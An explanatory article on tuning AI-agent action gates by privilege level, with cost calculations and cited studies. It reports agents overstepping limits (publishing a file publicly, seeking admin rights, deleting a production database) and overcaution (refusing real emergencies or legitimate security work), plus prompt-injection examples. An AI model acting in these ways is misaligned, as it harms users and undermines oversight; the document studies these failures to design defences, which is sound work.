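# Setting false-positive tolerances for AI agents by privilege level

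## The gate, its two errors and the agent's privilege level

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools to run commands, send messages or change records. Many operators put a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate checks an action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. A gate can stop legitimate work or let a harmful action through, and reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. How many wrong stops are worth accepting depends on what the agent could do if the gate failed and how much harm a wrong stop does.

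### Agents, tool calls and privilege

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools. NIST limited its questions to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which left out ordinary chatbots. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, uses almost the same definition, but with "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

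A tool call turns the model's text into an action. The model writes a structured request, such as the name of an e-mail tool with a recipient and a message. The scaffolding carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then picks its next call. One task can take dozens of calls.

An agent's privilege level is how much it can read, change or trigger, including through other agents it can instruct. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". In its example, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all that access and can alter contracts and approve payments.

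Three invented agents serve as the running examples from here on:

- The support agent answers customers' questions on a company's website. It can search the public help pages and do nothing else, so it barely counts as an agent.
- The office assistant reads its user's mail, including mail from strangers, and sends messages in the user's name.
- The infrastructure agent deploys software to the company's production systems (the live ones that customers depend on) and can delete servers and data from them.

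### How an agent comes to take a harmful action

Prompt injection is the best-known route. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, hoping to divert it from its user's task. For example, a stranger might send the office assistant's user an ordinary-looking invoice ending with instructions for the assistant to forward the user's files. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that this can work because current agents generally combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input without clearly separating them.

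In those tests, five injected tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average against a Claude model from October 2024. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom, so the average combines very different amounts of damage. Some newer models resist far better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside evaluator, who ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With no gate in place, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

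Many harmful actions involve no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three other causes: an overeager agent that goes beyond what its user would approve, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, and a misaligned model with a goal of its own. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a code base) and the agent began deleting the ones on the shared server. Below, "missed attack" covers all of these cases, since the gate has to stop the action whatever prompted it.

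### What the gate does

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the basic design. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the gate receives it along with the user's task and the history so far. The gate returns "allow" or "block". After a block, the agent halts or tries another plan. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) adds a third verdict, corrective feedback, and alerts a person once the agent has used up its retries.

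Some gates are lists of fixed rules about tool names or keywords. Others are classifiers, which score how harmful an action looks and compare the score with a cut-off. A growing number are language models that reason about the action in writing before they allow or block it. These models may not produce a score, but an instruction such as "err on the side of blocking" has much the same effect as lowering a classifier's cut-off.

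The gate flags an action when it classifies it as a suspected attack or as unauthorised, but the system does not have to block every flagged action. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), flagged calls go to a second model that can clear them. The second model reviewed 26.5% of the benign calls. In one configuration, its decisions cut the share of benign calls flagged by 8.4 percentage points, and it wrongly cleared 1 of 238 flagged malicious calls. Counting the first model's flags as blocks would therefore overstate how much legitimate work the whole system stopped.

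### The two errors, counted

Suppose the office assistant proposes 1,000 actions in a month, 20 of them harmful. (All the numbers here are invented.)

| | Gate allows | Gate blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate actions | 931 | 49 (wrong blocks) | 980 |
| Harmful actions | 4 (missed attacks) | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

A wrong block, or false positive, is a legitimate request or action that the gate stops. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions stopped, here 49 of 980, or 5%. A missed attack, or false negative, is a harmful or unauthorised action that the gate lets through. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions let through, here 4 of 20, or 20%. The base rate is the share of all checked actions that are harmful, here 2%. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that wrong blocks make the agent less useful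 and misses make it less secure.

A 5% false-positive rate means that the gate blocks 5% of legitimate actions. The share of blocks that are mistakes can be much higher. In the table, it is 49 of 65, or about three quarters, because harmful actions have such a low base rate that the 5% of legitimate actions blocked outnumber the harmful ones blocked. If only 2 actions in 1,000 were harmful and the gate kept the same two error rates, about 97% of its blocks would be wrong.

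It also matters whether the false-positive rate is measured per action or per task, because users care about finished tasks and a task contains many actions. At a 5% false-positive rate per action, a task of 20 legitimate actions has about a 64% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, which would lower the figure.

### Threshold and tolerance

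The gate blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm is at or above a threshold. Suppose the gate in the table has a threshold of 10%. If the operator lowers it to 2%, the gate also blocks every action with an estimate between 2% and 10%. If these are 98 legitimate actions and 3 harmful ones, wrong blocks rise from 49 to 147 (a false-positive rate of 15%) and missed attacks fall from 4 to 1 (a miss rate of 5%). The lower threshold is better if the 3 attacks would do more harm than the 98 extra interruptions.

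*Parallax* (2026) reports a real case of this trade-off. It tested its gate at two settings on 280 attacks and 50 legitimate cases. The default setting blocked 277 attacks and none of the legitimate cases. The maximum-security setting blocked all 280 attacks, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate cases (36%). The three attacks that only the maximum-security setting blocked were ambiguous: deleting a temporary file, sending data to a plausible-looking validation address, and running a command that lists a computer's settings. With only 50 legitimate cases, zero wrong blocks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the default setting is probably somewhat worse than this result suggests.

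The false-positive tolerance is the highest false-positive rate the operator accepts for a given role. The operator sets it by deciding how much disruption the work can bear, whereas the threshold is a setting on the gate. Both are percentages, which makes them easier to confuse. A low threshold wrongly blocks many actions, so it requires a high tolerance. An operator with a "high tolerance" for the infrastructure agent is therefore choosing a strict gate, although the phrase sounds lenient. In the example, the 2% threshold has a 15% false-positive rate, and an operator whose tolerance is 5% has to stay at the 10% threshold.

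Tolerance is also only an upper limit. Switching to a more accurate gate might reduce both wrong blocks and misses, and the operator would then have no reason to use up the rest of the allowance. An operator also can't work out the false-positive rate from the threshold without measuring, because the same threshold gives different rates on agents whose legitimate work looks different.

### Refusals, blocks and missing permissions

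If someone asks the infrastructure agent to delete a customer database and the database isn't deleted, there are at least three possible reasons, and only one involves the gate.

The model may have refused, meaning it declined the request in its reply and never made a tool call. Refusal comes from how the developer trained and instructed the model, while the gate is a separate decision about one concrete action. Refusal rates vary widely with the prompts. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 real chat prompts, a few of which may have been harmful. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology research prompts 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 41.7% of the time, though the test had only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. None of these figures estimates how often a gate would wrongly stop a tool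 call.

When an agent doesn't run a command, either the model refused the request or the model went along with it and the gate blocked the command. Measurements can confuse the two even for chat models, where the check covers text instead of tool calls. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged them separately. Jordan screened six models on public test prompts, and only Claude Opus 5 had a substantial share of prompts stopped by the provider's classifier. A single "refusal rate" would have counted those blocks as the model's refusals.

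The remaining possibility is that the agent never had permission to delete databases. A permission system doesn't estimate harm or apply a threshold, so the command fails regardless of who asked for it or why. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this layer as separate from the gate. A sandbox limits where the coding agent Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval step handles requests to go beyond those limits.

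Taking away a permission that an agent doesn't need prevents every misuse of that permission and interrupts no legitimate work. Security engineers call this least privilege. Choosing a threshold is hard only for the permissions that the agent needs.

### One setting for three agents

Now give all three agents the same gate, and assume for simplicity that the error rates from the example hold for each of them. At the 2% threshold, the support agent turns away 15% of customers with legitimate questions. In return it avoids some bad answers, from an agent that can read only public pages. At the 10% threshold the support agent does better, but one in five harmful commands from the infrastructure agent gets through, and a single one could erase a production database. A setting that suits either agent is badly wrong for the other. (Even with its own gate on by default, Anthropic still recommends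 that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.)

Making the gate stricter for agents with more privilege is a reasonable first approximation and works better than a single setting for all agents, but it is wrong in several cases.

Legitimate work at high privilege looks dangerous. *StepGuard* (2026) sorts a gate's 307 false positives by cause, and the largest group (134, or 43.6%) is benign use of sensitive tools. Deleting servers is part of the infrastructure agent's job, so a stricter gate will block a good deal of its legitimate work. If the gate stops the agent from undoing a faulty release during an outage, the outage lasts longer. The harm from a wrong block can therefore also rise with privilege, and it isn't obvious in advance whether it rises faster than the harm from a wrong approval.

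An agent with a given privilege level can also take actions that differ in how much harm they can do. The infrastructure agent may mostly read logs, and a strict threshold on log reading prevents very little harm. OpenAI lets Codex run commands without approval if they only inspect its server clusters. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

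The office assistant can do less damage than the infrastructure agent, but it is more exposed because it reads mail from strangers all day, so its base rate of harmful actions could easily be higher. It may also have more privilege than its list of permissions suggests. If the infrastructure agent accepts requests from the office assistant, a stranger's e-mail is two steps away from the production systems, and an operator who set the assistant's gate from its own permissions alone would have set it too loosely.

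## Estimating what a wrong block and a missed attack cost

To set a threshold for a role, the operator needs to estimate the average cost of a wrong block and of a missed attack. Rough estimates are enough. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two costs, which differs by a factor of ten or more from one agent to the next in the three running examples. The agents therefore stay in the right order even if each ratio is off by a factor of three.

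The operator lists the actions the role can take, rates each one, and then estimates how much harm a wrong block and a missed attack would each do. The infrastructure agent is the worked example because either error can do serious harm in that role.

### Listing and rating the actions

The list should come from the agent's permissions and logs rather than its job description, because an agent that hits an obstacle may try something unplanned. In one example from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent sought a role with full administrative control. "Publish a file on the open internet" therefore belongs on the list for any agent with network access, even one whose job is writing reports.

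Four properties of each action matter: how many systems or people it reaches, whether anyone can undo it, how sensitive the data is, and how easily a stranger's text could prompt it. The severity column below combines the first three. (All the ratings are invented.)

| Action | Reach | Reversibility | Data sensitivity | Exposure to outside content | Severity if harmful (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
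| Read logs | One service | Nothing to undo, unless data leaks | Medium | High: any visitor can get text into a log | 2 |
| Delete a server | One service | An hour to rebuild | Low | Low | 5 |
| Roll back a release | All customers | Minutes | Low | Low | 5 |
| Deploy a release | All customers | Minutes, if rollback works | Medium | Medium: releases include outside code | 6 |
| Delete a production database | All customers | Only from backups | High | Low | 9 |

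The severity score excludes exposure because exposure affects how likely an action is to be harmful, not how much damage it would do. The gate's probability estimate should already reflect exposure, so an operator who also raised the severity score would count it twice.

On Anthropic's 0–10 scale, a 0 is a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions on this scale after the fact. The model separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because deleting a database on its owner's clear instructions isn't a missed attack, however severe the deletion.

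An operator who uses the scale in advance should rate the harmful version of each action, because typical versions score low. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude scored about a million tool calls for risk from 1 to 10. Deploying bug fixes to production web applications averaged 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These averages come from ordinary traffic, presumably nearly all legitimate, so they are little help in estimating the harm a bad deployment would do.

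Reversibility and data sensitivity need separate ratings because an action can be risky on one and safe on the other. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about the permissions they give agents. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, but only 23.4% would never let an agent delete something. One interviewee relied on backups to make deletions recoverable, but backups can't undo the leak of a password or a customer list.

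### What a missed attack costs

Severity scores rank actions but don't measure their cost. An action scored 10 might cost a hundred times as much as one scored 7, so multiplying the score by a fixed sum would badly understate the worst cases. The operator has to estimate the cost of each outcome directly.

The damage from a missed attack varies, so its expected cost is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that one in ten of the infrastructure agent's missed attacks destroys production data and keeps the company offline for 17.5 hours. At $2,000 a minute, the outage costs $2.1 million. The other nine cost $100,000 each in repairs and shorter interruptions. The average is 0.1 × $2,100,000 + 0.9 × $100,000 = $300,000. The rare outcome contributes 70% of that average, so the estimate depends heavily on the guess of one in ten.

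The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes one such deletion. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a rental management platform, and the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the cloud provider later restored the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. With delayed deletion, the same missed attack causes an outage instead of a permanent loss. The operator can often reduce the cost of a miss this way without changing the gate, and would then need to redo the estimate.

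Published estimates of outage costs are reliable only to an order of magnitude. In a 2025 survey by the Uptime Institute (2026), 57% of respondents said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000, and one in five said their latest impactful outage cost more than $1 million. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, reports a median cost of $2 million an hour for high-impact outages. At that rate, any outage longer than half an hour would cost more than $1 million, which is hard to reconcile with the Uptime Institute's figures unless the two surveys cover very different companies or outages. PocketOS's 30-hour outage would have cost $60 million, which is almost certainly far too high. A company's own revenue per hour is a better starting point.

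### What a wrong block costs

The least harmful wrong block causes one retry. In Claude Code, the gate returns a reason with each block, and Anthropic says the agent usually finds another way to proceed. The wrong block then adds some computing and perhaps a minute's delay.

Some blocks leave the agent waiting for a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. The gate denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Seven is a tiny sample, and some of the denials were presumably correct, but the split suggests that operators should estimate the losses from retries and waits separately. A wait takes a few minutes if the user is at the keyboard,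 but it may last all night if the agent stops at midnight.

A wrong block can also end the task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested gates on agents that control robots. Without a gate, the agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. One gate with a false-positive rate of 26.76% cut completion to 45.15%, and a version with a rate of 18.12% cut it to 50.67%. If every wrongly blocked task failed, completion would be 45.3% (61.87% × 0.7324) and 50.7% (61.87% × 0.8188). The measured results match these almost exactly, so wrong blocks in this test ended the task rather than just forcing a retry.

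Coding agents recover more often, but not always. *AgentGuard* (2026) added learned safety rules to a coding agent, and reviewers judged that 55 of 300 runs lost legitimate work as a result, partly because the agent gave up on feasible tasks. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the process after repeated blocks. The loss from an abandoned task is the value of the finished work, or the cost of having a person do it.

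The most expensive case is a blocked rollback of a faulty release during an outage. If an engineer takes 25 minutes to notice the block, check the request and approve it, and the outage costs $2,000 a minute, the wrong block costs $50,000. The support agent can neither cause nor end an outage, so neither a wrong block nor a missed attack there can cause a loss like this. The infrastructure agent can use the same permissions to take production down or restore it, so greater privilege raises the cost of both errors.

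### When refusing does more harm than acting

*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tests agents that handle emergency reports, where failing to act can kill someone. The agents have simulated tools to dispatch responders, send public alerts, look up citizens' records and hand a case to a person. Of the 190 scenarios, 40 are real emergencies that require action, 38 are ambiguous reports that don't justify drastic action, and 112 contain attacks. Some attacks try to trigger a false alert or an overly broad records search, and others try to make the agent ignore an emergency.

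Each model ran under three conditions: with no defence, with a prompt to escalate and, "when in doubt, do not act", and with a "trust gate". The trust gate sends a consequential call to a person only if outside text matches a known injection pattern, and it comes with a prompt that marks such text as untrusted. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran all 190 scenarios under each condition (570 episodes). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each ran a subset of 45 under the same conditions (270 episodes), for a total of 840 scored episodes.

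Yusuf and colleagues call a missed emergency a "false negative" and an unwarranted action a "false positive". For a gate, the labels go the other way round. Failing to send help to a genuine caller has the same effect as a wrong block, because a legitimate action doesn't happen. Sending a false alert because of an attacker's message is a missed attack. (So is ignoring an emergency because an attacker said to, although there the harm comes from inaction.)

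Their measure of harm adds up both kinds of error, each with its own price:

H = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢuᵢ + dᵢoᵢ)

N is the number of scenarios. In scenario i, uᵢ is 1 if the agent failed to take a needed action and 0 otherwise, and oᵢ is 1 if it took a forbidden one and 0 otherwise. The weights cᵢ and dᵢ are the harm from these two failures, respectively, so a more cautious policy reduces overall harm only if the attack damage it prevents exceeds the harm from the extra emergencies it refuses. The experiment measures both amounts. Arrows in the table run from no defence to the cautious prompt.

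| Model | Real emergencies refused | Successful attacks | Harm | Harm with the trust gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% → 65.0% | 2.7% → 1.8% | 0.85 → 1.33 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% → 100% | 3.7% → 0% | 1.00 → 1.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 1.00 → 1.60 | 0.60 |

The cautious prompt changed attack success by at most 3.7 percentage points and produced the worst harm on all three models. On two of them, it led the agent to refuse every real emergency.

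The paper sets its own cost weights and leaves proper calibration to future work. No agent sent an unwarranted alert on an ambiguous report, and every successful attack worked by suppressing a response. Giving each missed emergency a weight of 9 and everything else a weight of 0 reproduces all nine harm scores, so any other positive weight for missed emergencies would give the same ranking. But with no false alerts, the experiment didn't test the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alerts.

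The small samples are a bigger problem. Judging by the percentages, the 100% figures are based on nine emergencies for Sonnet and eight for GPT-5. Microsoft's content filter stopped 11 to 15 of GPT-5's attack prompts per condition before they reached the model, so its 0% is based on as few as 12 attacks. All three models date from 2025. The scoring may also be harsh, because an agent that passed an emergency to a person still counts as having missed it if the scenario doesn't accept escalation as a sufficient response. If a human dispatcher would pick up the case within seconds, the actual harm is a short delay.

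Refusals depended on wording as well as danger. With no defence, Haiku refused 18% of emergencies presented as explicit call transcripts and 83% of those presented as terse disaster reports. An average false-positive rate can therefore hide a group of legitimate requests that are usually refused.

Cybersecurity has the same problem, since defenders and attackers use much the same vocabulary. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, including 43.8% of requests to harden a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none of the requests to analyse logs. The highest refusal rates were on work that a defender needs during an attack, so wrong refusals may be most common where they do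 the most harm.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of those that didn't. The two groups could differ in other ways, so Campbell and colleagues also removed the mention of authorisation from the first group, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. An operator therefore can't assume that adding "you are authorised to do this" to an agent's instructions will reduce wrong refusals.

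These were 2024 models, and the automatic refusal detector overcounted. In a check of 200 responses, it labelled 50% as refusals, while human annotators labelled 35%. But *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-5.4, also refused legitimate security work in two or three of five runs.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, encountered wrong blocks while investigating an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Having a substitute limited the harm from the wrong blocks,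 and an operator can prepare one in advance.

Most of these cases are refusals or provider filters, so the cost of the delay carries over to a gate but the rates don't.

### Users who avoid the gate

A user who finds the gate tiresome can approve its prompts unread, write rules that bypass it or switch it off, all of which let harmful actions through. The operator should count the resulting harm as an effect of wrong blocks and of needless prompts, which occur when the gate sends a legitimate action to a person for approval.

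Claude Code originally asked its users before running most commands. They approved 93% of the prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its August 2026 figures. Most of the commands were probably safe, which would partly explain the high approval rate. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more carefully than command prompts, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

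By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

Trębacz and colleagues saw the same behaviour at OpenAI. Users switched to a mode without restrictions, approved commands they didn't fully understand, or wrote very broad rules. A sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python".

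Both companies published these figures while promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts, but independent research supports the same conclusion. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of respondents said they approve requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems did this more often than others for six of the seven types of action, so an operator can't count on users to be more careful where the stakes are higher.

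*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions run without approval. People who review agents' code seem to habituate too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people and found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience.

Some of this comes from people supervising differently. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, but that experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works when an agent goes wrong slowly, but it would hardly have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

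The cost of avoidance can exceed the direct cost of a wrong block. In the earlier example, the office assistant's gate stopped 16 harmful actions a month. If a missed attack costs $5,000, a user who switches the gate off for a month adds $80,000 in expected losses. If one wrong block in 1,000 leads a user to do this, avoidance adds an average of $80 to the cost of each wrong block, compared with about $5 for the user's lost time. The operator can remove most of this cost by locking the setting, but users may still respond to prompts without reading them, and some will move to a tool the operator doesn't control.

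### Costs for the three agents

The table below assumes that users can't switch the gate off. All the amounts are invented, and an operator should replace them.

For the support agent, suppose one in five customers it wrongly turns away phones the company instead. Each call costs $5, so a wrong block costs $1 on average. A missed attack produces a bad answer drawn from public pages, and $20 covers the apology and correction.

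When the gate wrongly blocks the office assistant, its user loses five minutes, which costs $5 at $60 an hour. Most missed attacks cost about $1,000 to clean up, but 4% leak a contract or lead to a fraudulent payment and cost $100,000. The average missed attack therefore costs about $5,000.

For the infrastructure agent's ordinary work, half of the wrong blocks only lead to a retry and the other half take an engineer 30 minutes at $120 an hour, so a wrong block costs $30 on average. A missed attack costs $300,000, as worked out above. A blocked rollback during an outage has its own row. The cost of a missed attack is the same there, because an attacker could use a rollback to restore a version with a known security hole.

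| Agent and situation | Wrong block | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent (chat) | $1 | $20 |
| Office assistant | $5 | $5,000 |
| Infrastructure agent, ordinary work | $30 | $300,000 |
| Infrastructure agent, rollback during an outage | $50,000 | $300,000 |

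## Turning the costs into a threshold

Once an operator has a cost for each error, a short calculation gives the threshold. It is harder to estimate the probability that a given action is harmful, which the operator compares with the threshold. Harmful actions are so rare that most of even a good gate's flags are wrong, and many gates produce scores that aren't probabilities.

### The rule

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, C_block the cost of a wrong block and C_miss the cost of a missed attack. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

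- If the gate allows the action, there is a loss only if the action is harmful. The expected cost is p × C_miss.
- If the gate blocks the action, there is a loss only if the action is legitimate. The expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block.

Blocking is at least as cheap as allowing when (1 − p) × C_block ≤ p × C_miss. Collecting the terms in p gives C_block ≤ p × (C_block + C_miss), so the gate should block when

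p ≥ C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule in a more general form. Here it is with the invented costs from the previous section:

| Agent and situation | Wrong block | Missed attack | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent (chat) | $1 | $20 | 1/21 = 4.8% |
| Office assistant | $5 | $5,000 | 5/5,005 = 0.1% |
| Infrastructure agent, ordinary work | $30 | $300,000 | 30/300,030 = 0.01% |
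| Infrastructure agent, rollback during an outage | $50,000 | $300,000 | 50,000/350,000 = 14.3% |

The third row means the gate should block an ordinary infrastructure action even if it is 99.99% likely to be legitimate. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $300,000 is an expected loss of $30, which is also what a wrong block costs. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards, where it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably genuine.

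The infrastructure agent's threshold is about 1,400 times higher for a rollback during an outage than for ordinary work, although a missed attack costs the same in both. The difference comes entirely from the 25 minutes an engineer takes to approve a blocked rollback. If the company cut that to two and a half minutes, a wrong block would cost $5,000 and the threshold would fall to 1.6%, which would let the operator use a stricter gate.

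The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an operator overestimates that ratio by a factor of three, the threshold will be too low by a factor of about three (slightly less for the rollback).

Counting a loss twice can distort the ratio. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the situation just before the decision, which helps avoid this error. For example, an operator might charge the support agent's gate $1 for turning away a legitimate customer and also credit it with $1 for serving one. This doubles the effective cost of a wrong block and raises the threshold to 9.1%.

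Correct blocks can also cost money. If staff spend $500 investigating each attack that the office assistant's gate stops, a correct block saves $4,500 rather than $5,000. The threshold then rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

The rule allows the threshold to vary within a role. Fraud systems, for example, can recompute theirs for each payment from the amount at stake. *CASEL* (2026) does something similar for agents. It multiplies the probability that a tool call is wrong by the consequence if it is, then picks from six responses, including running the call in a sandbox and asking the user.

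### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

The rule needs the probability that this action is harmful. Many gates only flag an action or don't, so the operator has to work out how likely a flagged action is to be harmful, which depends heavily on the base rate of harmful actions.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the original base-rate argument about systems that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the test's accuracy alone. Suppose a medical test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick ones.

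Axelsson then imagined a small company whose computers write a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limited these systems.

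The same calculation works for a gate. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then

P(harmful | flagged) = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Suppose 1 action in 100,000 is harmful, and the gate catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of legitimate ones. Out of a million actions, 10 are harmful and the gate flags 9 of them. It also flags about 4,000 legitimate actions. The chance that a flagged action is harmful is therefore 9 in 4,009, or 0.22%.

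The office assistant reads mail from strangers, so assume that 1 in 10,000 of its actions is harmful. The same gate then flags 90 harmful actions and 4,000 legitimate ones per million, so about 2.2% of flagged actions are harmful.

| Agent and situation | Chance a flagged action is harmful | Threshold | Expected cost of allowing it | Expected cost of blocking it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
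| Support agent | 0.22% | 4.8% | $0.04 | $1 | Allow |
| Office assistant | 2.2% | 0.1% | $110 | $4.90 | Block |
| Infrastructure agent, ordinary work | 0.22% | 0.01% | $670 | $30 | Block |
| Infrastructure agent, rollback | 0.22% | 14.3% | $670 | $49,900 | Allow |

The same flag from the same gate justifies blocking the infrastructure agent's ordinary work, but not the support agent or the rollback. A stricter gate for the infrastructure agent is therefore appropriate most of the time, but a serious mistake during an outage.

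A flag from this gate multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by 0.9/0.004 = 225, whatever the base rate. For a flag to justify blocking a rollback, about 1 in 1,350 rollbacks would have to be harmful to begin with. An operator who believes that attackers often cause outages and then request rollbacks might accept that figure, but I expect it is far too high for most companies.

Published evaluations can hide this problem because their test sets contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of the detectors they built had a respectable score of 0.879 on the usual measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct at a 2% attack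 rate, and 0.4% at a 0.1% attack rate. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar fall for a prompt injection detector, with 89% of its flags correct when 1 input in 10 is an injection but only 7% when 1 in 1,000 is.

The kind of legitimate work an agent does matters about as much as the base rate. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. At a 2% attack rate, the share of correct alerts would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. The infrastructure agent's legitimate work is closer to the sessions that resembled attacks.

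Flags can be worth acting on even when most of them are wrong. Axelsson worried that a security officer would stop responding if even half the alarms were false. An automatic gate keeps responding however many are false, so blocking can be reasonable on the infrastructure agent even when 99.8% of flags are wrong. This holds only if the $30 covers everyone who has to deal with the block, including users who start looking for ways around the gate.

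### Choosing among a gate's settings

If a gate has an adjustable cut-off, the operator can add up the expected costs at each setting and pick the cheapest. Suppose the gate has the three settings below. The last three columns show the total cost of both errors per million actions, with the base rates used above. (The error rates are invented.)

| Setting | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Support agent | Office assistant | Infrastructure agent, ordinary work |
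|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 100% | $200 | $500,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Loose | 0.05% | 40% | $580 | $202,500 | $1,215,000 |
| Medium | 0.4% | 10% | $4,020 | $70,000 | $420,000 |
| Strict | 3% | 3% | $30,000 | $165,000 | $990,000 |

No gate is best for the support agent, even if a gate costs nothing to run. The medium setting is best for the other two agents. The infrastructure agent has a much lower threshold than the office assistant, but it also has a lower base rate, and in this example the two differences cancel out.

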